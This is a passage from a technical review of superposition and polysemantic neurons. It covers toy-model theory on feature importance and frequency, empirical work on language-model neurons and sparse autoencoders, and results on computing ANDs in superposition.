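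The limit of 2.5 depends on the numbers of features and neurons. With N features and D dimensions, the limit is (N − 1)/(D − 1), or roughly the number of features per dimension. It is 1.25 for six features and five neurons, and about 10 for 1,000 features and 100 neurons, so a feature must be more important relative to the others when there are more features per neuron. Importance also has a different scale here than in the storage model. Because vᵢ is inside the squared error, dropping a feature with 2.5 times the importance adds 6.25 times as much to the loss.

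Scherlis and colleagues trained networks of this kind and got a diagram close to the calculated one. The general shape stayed the same when they replaced the squares with ReLU or the similar but smoother GeLU. Features still switched abruptly between ignored and dedicated at high density, and passed gradually through sharing at low density.

The ratio does not carry over to other models. In the storage model with six features and three dimensions, a feature could keep sharing even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Its capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, which suggests that it formed an opposite pair with a less important feature. The proposed explanation is that the storage model builds small separate groups, each of which must use a whole number of dimensions, while the quadratic model puts all its sharing features into one large group and can divide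 capacity arbitrarily finely. Three opposite pairs fill three dimensions exactly. Giving one feature its own dimension would leave five features for two dimensions, which have room for only two pairs. With six features and five dimensions, four features can each have their own dimension while the least important two share one, and in that case the storage model did give a sufficiently important feature its own dimension.

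### A dedicated dimension is not yet a dedicated neuron

The paper's title mentions polysemanticity, but its calculation can't determine whether any neuron is monosemantic. Apart from the bias, the quadratic network's output is the sum of the squared neuron inputs, which is the squared length of the vector Wx. Rotating W changes the value at every neuron but not the length of this vector. The 45-degree turn that mixed "French" and "recipe" across two neurons would therefore leave the output, the loss and both capacities unchanged. A feature with capacity 1 has its own dimension, but not necessarily its own neuron.

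ReLU neurons form a privileged basis, so the loss of a ReLU network could favour features that line up with the neurons. Capacity does not measure this alignment, because it depends only on the dot products between feature directions. Scherlis and colleagues mention rotated features as another cause of polysemantic neurons but do not study them.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, apply the budget argument to single neurons. For each feature, they take the neuron most aligned with it and define the feature's isolation, s, as the neuron's variance from that feature divided by its variance from everything else. The network maximises the sum of importance × log(1 + s) over all features, under a limit on total isolation that grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Because of the logarithm, each further increase in a feature's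 isolation adds less to the sum.

In the solution, 1 + s is the feature's importance divided by the cut-off importance, below which features get no isolation. For one feature to account for 90 per cent of a neuron's variance, s must be 9, so the feature must be 10 times as important as one at the cut-off. This version has no cap at 1, so important features keep becoming more isolated as the network grows.

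Dravid and colleagues assume that a feature's importance falls as a power of its rank, so they predict that the number of neurons dominated by one feature grows more slowly than the network. They tested this by counting neurons with a close match in a separately trained model, reasoning that neurons dominated by one feature are easier to match. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters, the count grew roughly as the number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the neurons raised it by about 40 to 60 per cent. This fits the prediction, but the steepness of the importance curve is a free parameter that no one measured separately, and other theories could also predict slow growth. Dravid and colleagues also assume that a feature is worth more when a single neuron carries it cleanly. That assumption needs explaining, because later layers can add up the contributions of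 many neurons.

### The missing price list

Both versions of the argument start from a list of features and their importances, which nobody has for a real network, so a few researchers have tried stand-ins for importance. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the small language model Pythia-410M. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They used each dictionary feature's average squared activation as its importance and found that about 20 features dominated. But this measures how strong a feature is in the residual stream, and a strong feature may matter little to the predictions.

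In the comments on the forum post that introduced the capacity paper, one reader asked whether training could reshape the return curves so that features stopped sharing. An author agreed that increasing returns would have this effect, but said the team had no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions, so it wasn't clear what to penalise. Another question was about networks trained on real data. The reply was that the analysis could be done layer by layer if someone knew the features, but that finding them was the main obstacle.

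A reader then suggested skipping the full list and searching for whichever direction currently had the most extreme return. The author thought this was worth trying but feared it would fail even in a toy model with a known answer. A feature's return is not a linear function of its direction, so a mixture of several features can have a higher return than any one of them, and the search might settle on the mixture.

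## Do frequent features get their own neurons?

In the toy models so far, all the features in a model had the same density, and lowering it led more of them to share dimensions. This doesn't show whether a frequent feature is more likely to get its own dimension than a rare feature in the same layer. In language, features can differ hugely in frequency. "This token is a verb" applies many times on every page, while "this is about the Golden Gate Bridge" might not apply once in a thousand pages.

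Frequency is also separate from importance, and a feature's total effect on the loss depends on both.

### Two features with different densities

The two-feature calculation extends easily to this case. Feature 1 is active on a fraction p₁ of inputs and feature 2 on a fraction p₂, and everything else stays the same. Both are now active together on p₁p₂ of inputs, so the two costs are

cost of dropping feature 2 = I₂p₂/3

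cost of opposite directions = p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6

Both contain p₂, which cancels when we compare them. Feature 1 keeps the dimension to itself when

p₁ > 2·I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies only to feature 1. Feature 2's density doesn't matter, because making feature 2 rarer reduces the interference it causes and the benefit of representing it in the same proportion. If feature 1 is ten times as important as feature 2 and active on 30 per cent of inputs, it keeps its own dimension even if feature 2 appears on one input in a million.

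The formula again leaves out biases, which reduce the loss from dropping a feature. If the loss from sharing stays the same, including biases multiplies the threshold by 1 − 0.75p₂. This makes little difference when the partner is rare, but it lowers the threshold by more than a third when the partner is active on half of all inputs.

With equal importances and a rare partner, the threshold is close to 1, so sharing still gives a lower error than dropping feature 2 at almost any density, but the advantage shrinks as density rises. When both features are active, their two errors add up, on average, to the error from dropping feature 2, so sharing helps only on inputs where feature 1 is off. If feature 1 is active on 90 per cent of inputs, sharing removes only 10 per cent of the error from dropping feature 2, compared with 99 per cent if feature 1 is active on 1 per cent of inputs. *From Approximation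 to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about geometry, where a given overlap adds more error for a frequent feature because it collides with others on more inputs.

This matters when there is a choice of which features share a dimension. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three equally important features, one active on half of all inputs and the other two each active on a tenth. Pairing the two rare features adds 0.0033 to the loss, pairing the frequent one with a rare one adds 0.017, and dropping a rare one adds 0.033. The loss is lowest when the two rare features share a dimension, so the frequent feature gets its own.

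All of this assumes that features occur independently. A feature that is active on 90 per cent of inputs could still share a neuron, without interference, with any feature that appears only in the remaining 10 per cent.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested unequal densities by training the storage model to fit five equally important features into two dimensions. When all five features had a density of 0.05, their directions formed a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed the density of one feature and kept the other four at 0.05.

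Making that feature more frequent pushed the other four directions away from it, and making it rarer brought them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, a density of about 0.02, the model abruptly dropped it and stored the other four features as two opposite pairs.

The jump makes sense because neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and so overlap positively. Even a feature that is active on its own produces false readings for its neighbours, and the model has to cut these off with a negative bias, which opposite pairs don't need. Keeping the fifth feature therefore makes the model represent the other four less accurately, even on inputs where the fifth is absent, and below some frequency the model does better without it.

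As a feature became more frequent, the model gradually gave it more room, but when a feature became too rare, the model suddenly dropped it. The frequent feature still overlapped with others as long as the model represented all five in the plane. Gradient descent also had trouble moving between the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

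### Dedicated and shared neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took more than 100 features and looked for the neurons that represent each one in seven Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, specific compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation.

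They used sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict from a layer's activations whether a feature is present, and a sparse probe may use only k of the layer's neurons. Setting k to 1 finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature, and larger values show whether several neurons together do much better. The researchers scored each probe on text it hadn't seen in training.

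Context features, which apply to most or all of the tokens in a passage, often seemed to have their own neurons, mainly in the middle layers. One neuron fired on French text, another on code written in Go, and another on documents from the US patent office. The Go neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting text from that neuron's context and had almost no effect on its predictions for other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent.

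Compound words behaved very differently. The researchers chose 21 of them, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons in the early layers could distinguish a compound almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. No single one of these neurons identified "social security", but the summed activations of three of them did, with almost no false matches.

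Gurnee and colleagues found that the best 50 neurons for each compound predicted it better than the best 50 directions from a random set of axes, so the neurons are meaningful and not just an arbitrary set of axes. They also estimated from the weights that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

A language covers far more tokens than any one compound word, so this result fits the frequency account, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Only one two-word phrase can have just ended at any token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never occur together and can share neurons with little interference even if both are common. A phrase also either is "social security" or isn't, whereas a model has to build up its estimate that a text is French from many small clues. Gurnee and colleagues argue that graded features like this are harder to store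 with others, because a weak signal for one feature looks like interference from another.

They explain the context neurons mainly by importance and by this difficulty of sharing. French and Go code are much less frequent than verbs because most of the training text is English prose. But once a context feature is on, it stays on for the whole passage, so it would interfere with a feature sharing its neuron at every token where that other feature was active.

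Some very frequent features have no matching neuron. In the largest model, a probe for verbs picked out a neuron that fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain grammatical roles. The model seems to divide up grammar differently from grammarians. A feature can also lack a matching neuron because it is a combination of other features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender, whether they were alive, and their sport, so a model could represent "living female footballer" with those three neurons and not need another for the combination.

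The context neurons may also be less clean than they look. The French neuron fired on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons didn't fire on code comments. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they couldn't rule out a rare second feature, which would hardly show up in a random sample of text. For the French neuron, the most likely candidate would be a feature that never occurs in French text, because it could share the neuron without interfering with the French feature.

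### What happens as models grow

If features get their own neurons in order of frequency, larger models should have dedicated neurons for rarer features. Gurnee and colleagues found this for some features. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, and only the larger models had a single neuron that represented some of them well. On average, features relied on fewer neurons in larger models.

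Other features didn't follow the pattern. Parts of speech and compound words relied on about as many neurons in large models as in small ones. The smallest models used the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of text. Still other features seemed to appear and disappear with no clear trend.

Two processes probably have opposite effects on whether frequent features get their own neurons. One is that networks learn features roughly in order of how much each lowers the loss, so larger models also learn features that lower it less. The other is that larger models can split a general feature into several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though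 each neuron had become more specific. So a common, general feature can lose its neuron to several rarer ones as a model grows, the opposite of what ranking features by frequency would predict.

Single neurons also mattered less in larger models. Removing the French neuron from the model with 6.9 billion parameters, which has about 524,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by only 0.2 per cent. Other neurons may have served part of the same function. All seven models came from one family and trained on the same data, so it isn't clear how general these trends are.

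### A frequency threshold in learned dictionaries

The clearest relationship between frequency and representation comes from a study of learned features, not neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models.

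The researchers tested which concepts had their own feature. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and gave the model a prompt naming each one. They collected the five features that activated most strongly at the end of each prompt, had a language model describe what each feature responded to, and had a person judge whether any description identified that specific concept.

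Concepts that appeared often in the training text almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning features that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little below one mention per 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature nearly coincided for the three dictionaries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance of a feature.

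Templeton and colleagues speculate that this reflects Zipf's law, the tendency for the *n*th most common item in a collection to be about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary filled its slots from the most frequent concept downwards, its threshold would then be inversely proportional to its size.

This is good evidence that frequency determines which features get slots when slots are scarce, but these are slots in the autoencoder's dictionary, not neurons in the language model. The autoencoder was trained on text very similar to Claude's training data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the threshold came from the language model or the dictionary. Claude clearly represented more than the dictionary did, since it could list every London borough while the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A dictionary can also represent a concept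 without a dedicated feature, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. So even a concept frequent enough to get its own dictionary feature usually had no close match among the neurons.

### Do language models represent only frequent features cleanly?

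A network could give each of the most common features its own dimension and ignore the rest. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, call this weak superposition, as opposed to strong superposition, in which a network represents all the features but they overlap. They trained the storage model on features whose frequencies fell with rank, as word frequencies do, and found that it could end up with either kind of superposition on the same data.

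Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step, determined how many features a model stored. With enough of it, a model stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions. These were the most frequent features, and they hardly interfered with each other. Reversing the setting pulled the vector for each feature towards length 1, and the model then stored all of the features. Models with strong superposition had a lower loss than models of the same width with weak superposition.

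Even under strong superposition, frequent features had slightly longer directions and overlapped less with other features, while the model packed the rare ones closer together. But the number of these well-separated features was about half the square of the model's width, or around 800 for a model with 40 dimensions, which is far too many for each to have its own dimension.

Real language models looked like the strong case. In the unembeddings of four open model families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, every token had a direction of substantial length, including the rarest. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as in the toy model. These averages don't show whether frequent tokens also get more room in a real model. Like the scaling result from the same analysis, they concern the unembedding, not the MLP neurons.

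Frequent words can also share dimensions because they are correlated with other words. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examined an autoencoder with 800 dimensions trained on the words in natural text. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, which exploits correlations between words so that some of the overlap is useful. Another 4,073 words were in non-linear superposition, where the network has to filter out the interference. The storage model couldn't have shown this difference between more and less frequent words, because its features are independent.

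### Neurons for rare things

Neurons that respond only to rare, specific things are the hardest to explain by frequency. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons that respond selectively to a single person, place or other named entity. The researchers gave seven language models varied prompts about the same entity and looked for MLP neurons that fired consistently across them. In every model, these neurons were mostly in the early layers.

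The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing the neuron for one entity stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but didn't affect its recall of facts about others. For most entities, switching on a single neuron was enough to restore correct answers, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity.

The two-feature calculation doesn't easily explain neurons dedicated to rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a million would keep a dimension to itself only if it were about two million times as important as its partner. Allowing a choice of partners doesn't help, because sharing with a rare feature adds the least loss for any other feature. If Cammarata is right that most neuron poles have one main job, the problem is much larger, since there presumably aren't enough frequent jobs for every neuron in a layer of many thousands.

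However, the causal results for entity neurons varied between families of models, and a neuron that is selective among a list of entities may still respond to something not on the list. The early-layer neurons for compound words also looked almost perfect until Gurnee and colleagues tested them on a wider range of text.

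## Why would a feature need a neuron at all?

Importance and frequency help explain which features get their own dimension, but not why that dimension should be a neuron, or why a feature should involve neurons at all. Many features don't need a neuron. For example, when the current token is "security", the residual stream starts with a component along that token's direction. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the component remains many blocks later unless some layer happens to cancel it. Any later layer, or the unembedding, can read it with a dot product.

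A model can compute a weighted sum of features without an MLP neuron. If it has separate directions for French, Spanish and Italian text, a later layer can detect that text is in one of the three languages by taking the dot product of its input with the sum of the directions. An attention layer can also copy a feature from one token position to another without using an MLP neuron.

A model needs a neuron when it has to compute something that no weighted sum provides. Elhage and colleagues make this point by comparing the network with the brain, where neurons also carry out nonlinear transformations, so a dedicated neuron is a good way to handle a feature that needs such a transformation. By contrast, their copying network had ReLU neurons that its task didn't require.

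### Two tokens together

Suppose a model has to recognise the phrase "social security". Let *a* be 1 when the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 when the current token is "security". An attention layer has already copied *a* to the current position, so the stream contains both. The model needs a number that is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation AND. One ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes it:

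| Text | a | b | a + b − 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green tea" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "social media" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "airport security" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear reading has the form ua + vb + c, where u, v and c are fixed numbers. Its values for "green tea" and "social security" add up to u + v + 2c, and so do its values for "social media" and "airport security". For AND, the first pair must add up to 1 and the second to 0, so no choice of numbers works. The best linear reading, (a + b)/2 − 1/4, is off by 1/4 in all four cases. It gives 0.75 for "social security" and 0.25 for "social media".

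That reading is still highest for "social security", so a cut-off at 0.5 would isolate the phrase, but the cut-off is the nonlinear step. Without it, every phrase containing only one of the two words would add a partial "social security" signal to the stream, and a language model has very many phrases to recognise.

Gated neurons in newer models can do the same thing by multiplying. If the gate vector responds to *a* with strength 4 and the input vector responds to *b* with strength 1, the activation is Swish(4a) × b. Without a bias, this is about 3.9 when both tokens are present and exactly 0 otherwise.

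### Absolute values with too few neurons

To study neurons that have real work to do, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its input features. A feature is zero on some inputs and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

A linear readout can't compute an absolute value, but two ReLU neurons can, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained network learned this solution, using one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values.

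The main experiment had 100 features, 40 neurons and importances of 0.8ⁱ. At two neurons each, there was room to serve only 20 features cleanly. Elhage and colleagues varied the density and judged by eye how mixed the neurons were:

| Density | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | all monosemantic |
| 0.1 | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | a small number highly polysemantic, serving features of low importance |
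| 0.01 | more of them polysemantic |
| 0.003 | the polysemantic neurons more mixed than before |
| 0.001 | all highly polysemantic |

Between the two extremes, the neurons that serve the most important features tend to stay clean while the rest share. The copying network behaved the same way, but even its top feature had lost its own neuron at a density of 0.08, whereas many neurons here are still clean at 0.01. This difference may come from the importances rather than the gate. The twentieth feature is only about 1/70 as important as the first, so representing the features left without neurons was hardly worth any interference. Elhage and colleagues also warn that losses at different densities aren't comparable, because changing the density changes the task, so the experiment can't measure how much the network gained by sharing.

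Many of the neurons had one large input weight, for a primary feature, and several small ones, for secondary features. A neuron might have a weight of 1 on its primary feature and 0.2 on each of several others. If only one feature is active at a time, any activation above 0.2 must come from the primary feature, while an activation of 0.1 could come from any of them. A neuron can therefore seem to respond to one feature in its strongest examples and to several in its weak ones. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in earlier work on language models, though they call the resemblance only suggestive.

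They also traced how two features can share a gate while interfering with each other unequally. Suppose one neuron handles the positive side of feature A and the negative side of feature B. With ordinary sharing, the input weights are 1 for A and −1 for B, and both output weights are 1. When A is 0.6 and B is absent, the neuron adds 0.6 to both outputs, so B's output is wrong by 0.6. When B is −0.6 and A is absent, A's output is wrong by 0.6.

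The trained network instead used input weights like 2 and −1/2, with output weights of 1/2 and 2. The output still has the right size for each feature, since 2 × 1/2 and 1/2 × 2 both equal 1. But B at −0.6 now adds only 0.15 to A's output, while A at 0.6 adds 2.4 to B's. A second neuron subtracts heavily from B's output whenever A would have caused this false reading, so the total falls below zero and the output ReLU sets it to zero. A then has almost no interference, and B is affected mainly when both features are active.

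This arrangement, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition, also makes the neuron hard to label. Someone who looked at its inputs would call it an A neuron, because A activates it four times as strongly as B does, but its output weight to B is the larger one.

### How many gates can neurons share?

Language models probably need far more gates than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that large models know about little-known people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons. Recognising a first name followed by a surname takes the same kind of gate as recognising "social security".

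In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how few neurons can compute the AND of every pair among *m* features, each either 0 or 1, when only a small number *s* are active at once. Using one neuron per pair requires m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires whenever at least two features in its subset are active. A later layer reads the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

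Suppose each subset holds a tenth of the features. When "social" and "security" are both active, every neuron in the average for that pair outputs 1 or more. When "social" is active alongside an unrelated feature, say "recipe", only the neurons whose subsets also contain "recipe" fire. These are about a tenth of the neurons in the average, so the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0. Smaller subsets reduce this error, but fewer subsets then contain any given pair, so the layer has to be wider to keep the average reliable.

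Hänni and colleagues prove that the error stays below a chosen tolerance ε if the layer has

d = Õ(1/ε²)

neurons. The tilde means that the formula leaves out powers of the logarithm of *m*. The width therefore hardly grows with the number of features, at least on paper. The omitted factor is the eighth power of the logarithm, and Shi and colleagues work out that for a million features this is about 25 billion. One neuron per pair would take about 500 billion. Taken literally, with a tolerance of 0.1 that multiplies the width by 100, the shared layer would be the larger of the two. So the result describes how the cost grows and can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer.

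This first result assumes that each input feature arrives on its own axis. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, as in a residual stream, the width needed rises to Õ(√m/ε²). Small errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues put a layer that reduces them between computing layers. A deep network can then imitate a circuit with *m* gates per layer using Õ(m^(2/3)s²) neurons per layer, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. For a fixed *s*, and leaving out logarithms, 10,000 neurons per layer could imitate a million gates per layer.

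Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on sharing by counting. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs, with its weights determining which list. There are at least m′! such lists, counting different orders as different, so the weights have to hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows like m′ log m′. A layer with *n* neurons in this setting has about n² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight,

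n = Ω(√(m′ log m′))

which means that *n* must grow at least as fast as the expression in brackets. For a million ANDs the weights need about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix with one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit. It uses O(√m′ log m′) neurons and makes no errors when at most two input features are active.

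The limit also means that *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They can store far more, since the number of features that fit into *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*. The small widths reported by Hänni and colleagues are consistent with the limit because, as Shi and colleagues explain, a layer that computes all pairs always computes the same set, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

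Sparsity matters for computation as much as it does for storage. When more than two features can be active, Adler and Shavit's network needs more neurons by a factor that grows like v·2ᵛ, where *v* is the number of active features. Going from two active features to 20 multiplies that factor by about 2.6 million. A better design might avoid many of these extra neurons, but it may not be able to avoid them all. Adler and Shavit note that if a single layer could compute m′ ANDs with far fewer than m′/log m′ neurons without assuming sparsity, this would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in the theory of algorithms. So when features are dense, computing many of them probably takes nearly one neuron each, which agrees with the clean neurons at high density in the absolute-value network.

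### Does training find shared gates?

The weights in these constructions were derived mathematically, and gradient descent may never find them. One reason for optimism, from Hänni and colleagues, is that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable to within a small error. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained on the all-pairs task learned a similar solution, with each AND read from a dense combination of many neurons. Freezing the first layer at random values still gave a similar pattern, and training that layer instead improved the loss only by a constant factor.

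But if a random, untrained layer contains a readable signal for "social security", finding that signal in a trained model doesn't show that the model uses it.

A cleaner test is whether a trained network computes more functions than it has neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues built one that seemed to, with 50 ReLU neurons and the task of computing the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Computing 50 of these perfectly and ignoring the other 50 would give a loss of about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 while treating all the features much alike.

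Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the set-up. The network had a residual connection and passed its inputs through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. Together these changed the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of every feature into the output for every other. Because the extra term is linear, a network can lower its loss by fitting part of it without computing any more ReLUs. The advantage shrank when Bhagat and colleagues made M smaller and disappeared when M was zero, even if they first trained the network with the mixing term and then fine-tuned it without the term. They haven't fully explained how the trained network works, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars,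 but the advantage's disappearance at M = 0 is hard to reconcile with the original reading.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, so any large gain had to come from features sharing neurons. They gave each feature a density of 0.02. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 features about equally well. Its loss was then about 1/28 of the loss it would have had if it ignored half of the features.

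In that second network, each feature used between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served between 10 and 12 features. To check that the choice of neurons identified the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons used by another. The strongest output was always the second feature. The outputs were systematically too small, which limits how much each feature leaks into the others that share its neurons.

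The result under squared error seems to conflict with the absolute-value network, which also trained on squared error but shared its neurons freely at low density. The likely reason is that the absolute-value network has a ReLU on its output, which can remove negative interference, and asymmetric sharing depends on that removal. The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has a linear output, so all interference counts as error. An MLP layer in a transformer is between the two. It adds its result to the residual stream without a ReLU, but neurons in later layers can filter what they read.

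Some evidence suggests that large models do filter in this way. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations barely altered the output. They treat this as weak evidence of error correction. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported evidence from similar disturbances that large language models correct errors in specific features. These results support the theory, but they don't show how many gates neurons share, because a model without shared gates might also tolerate small disturbances.

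### Sharing a gate or owning one

The need for a gate is the best available explanation for why features use neurons at all. It also explains why some features don't, such as a token's identity, which a model can pass along unchanged.

Almost any feature that a model computes needs a gate somewhere, so that need doesn't explain which features get their own neurons. Recognising a compound word such as "social security" takes an AND, and in Gurnee and colleagues' models a few shared neurons computed it together, much as in the averaging of Hänni and colleagues. Deciding that a text is French takes a threshold, which is also a gate, but Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron seemed to do this alone.

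So the difference between features that get their own neurons and features that share them must come from something other than the gate, such as how often the features are active together or how much their errors matter. In theory, a feature can even use a gate without aligning with any particular neuron, as in the all-pairs network that read each AND from a dense mixture. An AND that matters little and rarely occurs can be read well enough from an average over neurons that mostly compute other things.

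## Can chance or the training objective decide which neurons are clean?

The explanations so far depend on how much a feature's errors matter, how often it occurs, and whether computing it takes a gate. Two features that are alike in all these ways can still end up differently, one with its own neuron and the other sharing one, because training starts from random weights. The choice of loss function can also make a mixed neuron more useful than a clean one.

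### Two features that land on the same neuron

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue that features can end up sharing neurons even when there are enough neurons for all of them. They trace this to chance at the start of training, and name regularisation and noise in the neurons as two conditions that bring it about. A preliminary report on the project, the forum post *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the case of regularisation. Its network resembles the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, but has at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n):

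x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the hidden activations for feature i are the entries of its direction Wᵢ, one per neuron. The loss includes the squared error and an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, because a direction of length 1 has an absolute sum of 1 if it lies along a single neuron's axis but 10 if it is spread evenly over 100 neurons.

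At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron, and one of these weights is the largest by luck. Training then pushes the feature's direction towards length 1, and the push on each weight is proportional to the weight's size. The penalty pulls all the weights towards zero at the same rate, λ. Leaving out constant factors, a weight w therefore grows only if

|w| > λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²)

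With λ = 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. The threshold rises as the length of Wᵢ approaches 1, which eliminates one weight after another. After a training time of roughly 1/λ, only one neuron is left, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

Sometimes two features have their largest weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the model wrongly outputs a positive value for one feature when the other is active. This error shrinks both weights during training until at least one of the features is no longer represented by the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false outputs are negative and the output ReLU sets them to zero. Since the two features never occur together in this data, sharing the neuron does not increase the loss, and the neuron stays mixed.

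Two given features have the same largest neuron with probability 1/m, and in half of those cases the signs are opposite. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of mixed neurons is

n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m)

256 features form 32,640 pairs. A layer of 256 neurons should have about 64 mixed ones, and a layer of 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, should still have about four. The trained networks in *Incidental polysemanticity* covered this range and fitted the formula well. The expected number of mixed neurons falls below one only when the layer has about 16,000 neurons.

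The neurons here are mixed without crowding, although the two are usually linked. Shi and colleagues measure superposition as the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension, which is only 1/16 in the layer of 4,096 neurons.

One commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on never showing two features at once, and expected far fewer mixed neurons, perhaps none, if features switched on independently. The post's author agreed that this needed testing but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The objection is right about the loss, but it is less clear that training would undo an opposite pair. Once the penalty has driven a feature's weights on all the other neurons to zero, the push that would regrow them is also zero, because it is proportional to their size. According to the post, networks could get stuck in this way.

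A bigger worry is that much of this may not carry over to language models, which are rarely trained with an L1 penalty on their activations. The post suggests that nonlinear activation functions or normalisation might also concentrate each feature in one neuron, but doesn't test this. ReLU neurons also can't hold an opposite pair, but features can share a neuron harmlessly in other ways. For example, two features that never appear in the same context could share one if later layers can use the context to tell them apart.

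If chance causes some neurons to mix features, a small change to training might separate them. The post proposes copying a mixed neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training for a few more steps. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature.

### Similar loss, different neurons

Clean and mixed solutions also tied in larger toy networks trained without any penalty on activations. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated 512 features, each active on 1/64 of inputs, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the original features. They scored each neuron by presenting each feature alone at full strength and dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its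 responses to all 512. They called a neuron monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

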